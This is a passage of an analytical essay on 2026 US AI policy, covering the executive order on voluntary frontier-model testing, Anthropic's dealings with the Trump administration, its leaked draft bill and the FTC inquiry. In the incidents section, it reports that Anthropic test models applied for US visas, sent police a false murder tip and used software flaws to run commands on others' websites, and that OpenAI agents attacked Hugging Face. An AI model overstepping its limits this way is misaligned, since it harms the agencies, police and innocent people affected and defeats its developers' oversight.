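The same article reported that the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and had described its early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The executives could therefore have objected before the plan changed. Warren and Blumenthal's letter later named the same three companies as objecting to compulsory tests.

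The scheme became weaker in two stages.

| | Early plan, May | Draft ready for signature, 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time allowed | 60 days, then a 75-day trial with limited users | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Power to block a model | Yes | No | No |

The administration had dropped compulsory testing by 19 May. That day, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed AI companies, banks, chipmakers and others on a voluntary framework, The Information reported. Anthropic attended the briefing. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May.

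David Sacks had left his White House post by then but still had influence. He first indicated that he could accept the draft order. Late on Wednesday 20 May, he began to object that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The article also names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the callers. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, also reports that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key part in the lobbying.

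The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, Lawfare reported. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) adds that he had not really wanted to regulate AI.

On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to Trump urging him to sign the executive order on AI and asking for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

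Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. A person familiar with the negotiations told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). This is consistent with The Decoder's account if some officials reopened the question of compulsory tests after the cancelled ceremony. Most of these details come from unnamed people, who may have exaggerated their own side's influence or their opponents'.

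### What the order does

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, runs secret tests of how well an AI model can carry out cyberattacks. If the model is capable enough, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

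The order gave Bessent, as Treasury secretary, a central role. He had 60 days to design the framework with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The order also required him to set up a clearinghouse in which the government and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Much of the order is about this kind of defence, which Bessent was still asking for in October.

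The order covers less than Amodei's proposals of the same month. It selects models only by their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Bessent therefore cannot have been relying on this section when he told Axios in October that the administration could intervene against an unsafe model. But his remark suggests that Sacks had reason to worry about a voluntary system turning into something stricter.

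Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Amodei made a similar demand later that month.

Both companies reportedly objected in May, possibly to details such as who would do the testing. OpenAI wanted a Commerce Department unit to do it, but the signed order gives an intelligence agency the leading role. A less flattering explanation is that a company risks little by asking for a strict law when it has just seen the president reject one. No published account quotes Anthropic's objections.

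### The dinner and the praise

Relations looked poor again by late September. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, and one of his posts named Amodei. Amodei's opponents sent the White House a brief describing his "long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties". As Constantin notes, the brief was not an internal White House document, and nobody has established who wrote it. Then, on 25 September, Anthropic lost its case in Washington.

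Trump had dinner with Amodei two days later. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, Trump invited him personally after Amodei missed the state dinner for Xi Jinping the previous week because of a scheduling conflict. A senior official told them that months earlier some people had advised against such a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

The dinner was Amodei and Trump's first one-on-one meeting. Some outlets called it their first face-to-face meeting, but Amodei had written in his reply to Sacks that he and Trump "had a good conversation" at an energy summit in Pennsylvania in 2025.

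Amodei kept lobbying for a law. On Monday he met John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, who was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. On Tuesday, at the White House, he told reporters that if the industry and the government worked together, the country could win while keeping AI safe. Trump called him excellent, according to 凤凰网's *化敌为友 特朗普称赞Anthropic CEO"很出色"* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

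The compliment meant little by itself, because Trump was generous to everyone that day. He also called Jensen Huang handsome, and told reporters that there was an "unbelievable feeling in this room" and that the executives "want to do the right things" (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). He still rejected new safety rules, and the Pentagon's label stayed in place. Even Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, was pleased, and wrote that the companies that signed the Accord were "accepting responsibility".

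Mark Zuckerberg had already shown that a company could win Trump over. Trump had attacked Meta for suspending his accounts after the January 2021 Capitol riot. During his second term the company settled his lawsuit, ended its fact-checking programme, hired executives he liked and gave money to projects he supported. By September 2026 Zuckerberg was drafting the Accord. Anthropic had made no comparable change. It had kept its limits on military use and was still suing the government, so its improved relations with the administration had a weaker basis. Curi and Caputo wrote that earlier signs of warmth that year had quickly faded.

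### Was the private questioning official?

Little in this history suggests that the administration was behind the questions Huang and others asked Amodei on 29 September. The accounts attribute the questions to industry leaders, not to any official. Huang also had his own reasons to ask them, since he had been arguing with Amodei about chip exports and the dangers of AI for more than a year.

凤凰网 reported that White House aides and advisers were in the smaller group where the conversation took place. Some of them may have agreed with the questions or joined in, but nobody has reported that an official asked Huang to raise the subject.

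The administration had usually pressured Anthropic openly. Sacks posted his accusation on X, Hegseth set a deadline and then imposed the supply chain label, and Trump named Amodei in a post. Trump did not need a go-between that week either, since he had told reporters before Sunday's dinner that he would bring up the slowdown with Amodei himself.

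## Did the administration treat Anthropic differently afterwards?

Relations worsened again within two weeks of the White House lunch, but Amodei's warnings do not seem to have been the main cause. Officials thought Anthropic had been slow to tell them what its models had done on government websites, and then a bill that the company was quietly showing to Congress leaked. Curi gave these as the two reasons the administration was "once again disgruntled" with Anthropic in late October. The formal steps the administration took that autumn also applied to other AI companies.

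### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On Thursday 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had applied for American visas through the public form on the department's website, once in May and 19 times in August. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not broken into any of the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

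Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes a tip of this kind that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty. A tip like that can waste a detective's time, and a more specific one could have pointed to an innocent person.

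Anthropic published a report on these and other incidents on the evening of Friday 9 October. Some models had used basic software flaws to run commands on other organisations' websites, and some had got around restrictions on access to public data. Some of the websites were run by federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic did not name because some of those affected had asked it not to. Anthropic considered the incidents less severe than some it had reported earlier. It restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

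The known harm was small, but Anthropic took a worryingly long time to notice it. The government says Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first visa application. A company that takes that long to find a false form on a government website could also be slow to find something worse. The incidents therefore support Amodei's warnings about loss of control, but they also make his company look less careful than he had suggested.

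### Was Anthropic "hiding the ball"?

Officials were angry because Amodei did not mention the incidents when he was at the White House on 29 September. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. The Accord, which Amodei signed that day, says companies should make sure their models do not enter technical systems in unintended ways.

Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. Nobody has published exactly when it discovered the incidents, so it is unclear whether Amodei knew about them by the time of the lunch. If Anthropic found them on 30 September, he had nothing to disclose at the lunch the day before, and the company took eight days to tell the State Department. If it found them on 20 September, his silence at the lunch is harder to excuse, and the company took 18 days to tell the department.

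The two sides also disagreed about when a company should report. An early warning lets the people affected protect themselves, but the first account of an incident is often wrong. American banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident, and can supply details later. Anthropic could have done something similar, although no comparable federal deadline applied to AI companies at the time.

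Publishing on a Friday evening made matters worse. Curi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both often released bad news on Friday nights, and that regulators wondered whether the companies were trying to limit the damage before their IPOs or were just inexperienced in Washington. The complaint that Amodei had said too little about a danger came four days after Moreno complained that he said too much.

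### The Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic's disclosure prompted the first "action" of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up under Jay Clayton a few days earlier. The Force told all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the action as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

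Their statement cited no law requiring companies to report and named no penalty for staying silent. It referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading companies, apparently the voluntary Accord. Ignoring the instruction would still be risky, because the government has other ways to hurt a company, as the Pentagon showed when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The Force singled out Anthropic in one respect, by accusing it of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" is a strong word because it usually implies intent to deceive, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic's staff wanted a model to apply for visas. But the Force did not exist when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so there is no equivalent statement about OpenAI to compare this one with.

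Amodei had himself asked in June for a law requiring companies to report safety incidents promptly. The Force's statement did not define an incident, set a deadline or specify who would receive reports, all of which a law could do, and AI companies were still asking for clarity two weeks later. Anthropic said it was working with the Force as it developed a reporting process.

The choice of leaders may discourage companies from being candid. The co-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Anthropic was therefore expected to admit its mistakes to a group led partly by officials from an agency that was investigating it and a department it was suing. In aviation, by contrast, which Amodei had suggested as a model for AI regulation, pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the Federal Aviation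 Administration generally does not use them to punish the people who wrote them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. It would have required outside evaluators to check frontier developers and given the government a way to stop a dangerous model, as Amodei had proposed in June. Many of the people who had wanted such a law were nevertheless appalled by the details. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe the conditions for blocking a model:

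- There must be a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must ask a federal court for an order and make its own case, separate from anything an evaluator has found.
- The court must decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and must consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

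Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

The draft also barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. That would have ended the right to intervene that Bessent had claimed for the administration two weeks earlier. Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company trying to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary decisions, because an official who can block any model can also punish a critic. But the draft would also have constrained honest officials. Congress could guard against abuse less drastically, for example by letting Commerce block a model immediately but requiring it to defend the decision in court within 30 days.

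#### The threshold of 50 deaths

The figure of 50 deaths sounded callous because it seemed to treat 49 as acceptable, but Anthropic did not invent it. California's law on frontier AI uses the same figures, 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, to define the catastrophic risks that developers have to plan for.

But the number has a different effect in each text. It makes sense to require special plans only for the largest disasters, but much less sense to forbid the government to block a model that it expects to kill 40 people. The word "imminent" may be an even bigger obstacle, because officials could know that a model could help someone build a biological weapon without knowing whether anyone was about to use it. No known incident in 2026 came close to the threshold, though the swarm that Amodei feared would exceed it hundreds of times over.

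#### The state laws it would have replaced

The other dispute was over federal preemption. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

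The bipartisan Frontier Act would override state laws too, but it sets standards for the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register with Commerce, and the companies they inspected could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Commerce could never set stricter standards, so only Congress could respond if AI became more dangerous. This was an odd proposal from a company that thought AI was advancing much faster than the law. Hashim did think the draft improved on the Frontier Act in some ways, including better rules on protecting models from theft and ways of handling models that escape.

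#### What Anthropic defended and what it withdrew

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic also said it opposed preemption unless Congress established rigorous federal rules. It had held the same position in 2025, but its critics thought its own draft did not meet that condition.

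Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier took a noticeably different position. The table draws on accounts of the essay in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

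| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who register but need no licence | Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license |
| When a model can be blocked | When a court finds an imminent risk above the threshold | When it reaches certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security |
| State laws | No longer apply to disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Can go further than federal law in most areas |

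Amodei also wrote that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This should have addressed Bessent's accusation that AI companies wanted the government to take over their liability.

The episode damaged Anthropic in Washington, where Curi found growing distrust of the company, which had proposed something it had broadly opposed and then partly retracted the proposal. But the strongest public criticism came from people who shared Amodei's fears and thought Anthropic was asking for too little.

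### The Federal Trade Commission

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency was looking for violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

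The timing and scope of the FTC inquiry suggest that it was not revenge on Amodei. It began in the summer, before his September essay and before Huang, Bessent and Moreno objected to his warnings, and it also covers OpenAI. The summer's hacking incidents are enough to explain it. Political hostility could still affect how hard the FTC presses each company, and the public does not know enough about the demands to compare them.

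The law the FTC is using also gives a reason to doubt that the agency is retaliating for Amodei's warnings. A frank warning about a product makes it harder to prove that the company deceived its customers. Anthropic's reassuring statements about how carefully it tests its models put it at more legal risk than the warnings do.

Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and force it to make design changes. In its prospectus, it warned more broadly that government bodies might selectively target the company because of its public statements on AI policy. Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that this could include action against its foreign employees' visas. A prospectus lists possible risks, and Rahman's article gives no example of the government taking such action.

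### How Trump treated Huang

The administration treated Huang much more warmly than Anthropic that autumn. Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science on 8 October, the day Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. In November, Nvidia's board removed Huang as chief executive. Trump telephoned a board meeting to argue for his return, and the board then unanimously reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after his removal.

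*Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that a federal investigation into Huang's alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative was still under way. Nvidia said input from senior government officials had made its board confident that his return posed no national security risk. So the administration vouched for Huang on national security while the Pentagon still called Anthropic a security risk.

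The contrast shows how valuable Trump's friendship can be to a technology company, but it is weaker evidence that he punished Amodei for warning about AI. Huang had been close to Trump for well over a year, and Nvidia matters enormously to the stock market. Its shares rose more than 30% on the day he returned as CEO. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials spent a weekend on the effort and cited economic concerns. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began long before the September essay.

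### Bessent's complaint and the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Nine days later, WORLD reported that Bessent blamed technology companies' messaging for the public backlash against AI. In October he had accused some people in AI of offering no solutions. Blaming the industry's messaging brought him closer to Moreno's position.

Bessent was probably right that the messages had some effect, but the election campaign suggests other causes. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Voters could see that their bills had gone up without hearing it from a chief executive. Bessent's explanation fits jobs best, because Amodei did help to make them a political issue. Bessent also had a reason to blame companies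 for the backlash rather than the administration's preference for self-regulation, since the administration had just lost an election.

The new majorities take over in January 2027 and will control the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Officials will then find it harder to ignore questions such as those Warren and Blumenthal asked about lobbying. The committees can also question Anthropic. Warren, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin all wrote to the company about its safety in October, and as senior Democrats on their committees they are in line to chair them.

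Passing a law will be more difficult. A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds majority in both houses. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the AI newsletter Transformer, judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still require Trump's signature.

Some Democrats wanted action before January. In late November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting* (Mills, 2026) quotes Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii calling it "absolutely indefensible" to delay until the next year. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted independent examiners inside the companies immediately, which is close to the first step of Amodei's plan. Bernie Sanders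 called for a halt to advanced AI development, a step Amodei continued to oppose.

### Did any of them change position?

Amodei changed the most, though not in the way his critics wanted. In his essay of 30 November he repeated his call for a slowdown and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said no particular incident had caused the decision. Huang and Bessent had both argued that a worried company could slow down by itself. Anthropic was now doing so with one model, though nothing suggests that their criticism persuaded Amodei.

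Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait gives staff some time to find faults in a model before it can pass them on to later ones. Outside evaluators had also begun working inside the company, as Amodei had promised in September.

Six weeks is a real concession, since Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small compared with the acceleration that worries him. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still improve its models about 1.8 times as much in a year as it had at the old speed. Investors did not appear alarmed, as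 Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement.

Amodei was conciliatory towards the administration. He praised the White House for taking steps to set up an incident hotline with China, and cited the Accord as support for outside evaluators. But Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also backed three bills aimed at restraining China, so his disagreement with Huang over chip exports continued.

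Huang and Moreno do not appear to have revised their views. Bessent had shifted his complaint from missing solutions to messaging, but had not withdrawn his advice to slow down. Moreno had wanted Amodei to talk more about what AI could do for people. The November essay opens with the hope of curing major diseases, but so did the September essay, which came out three weeks before Moreno wrote his letter. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's best safety practices are inadequate, called these hopeful openings the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays.
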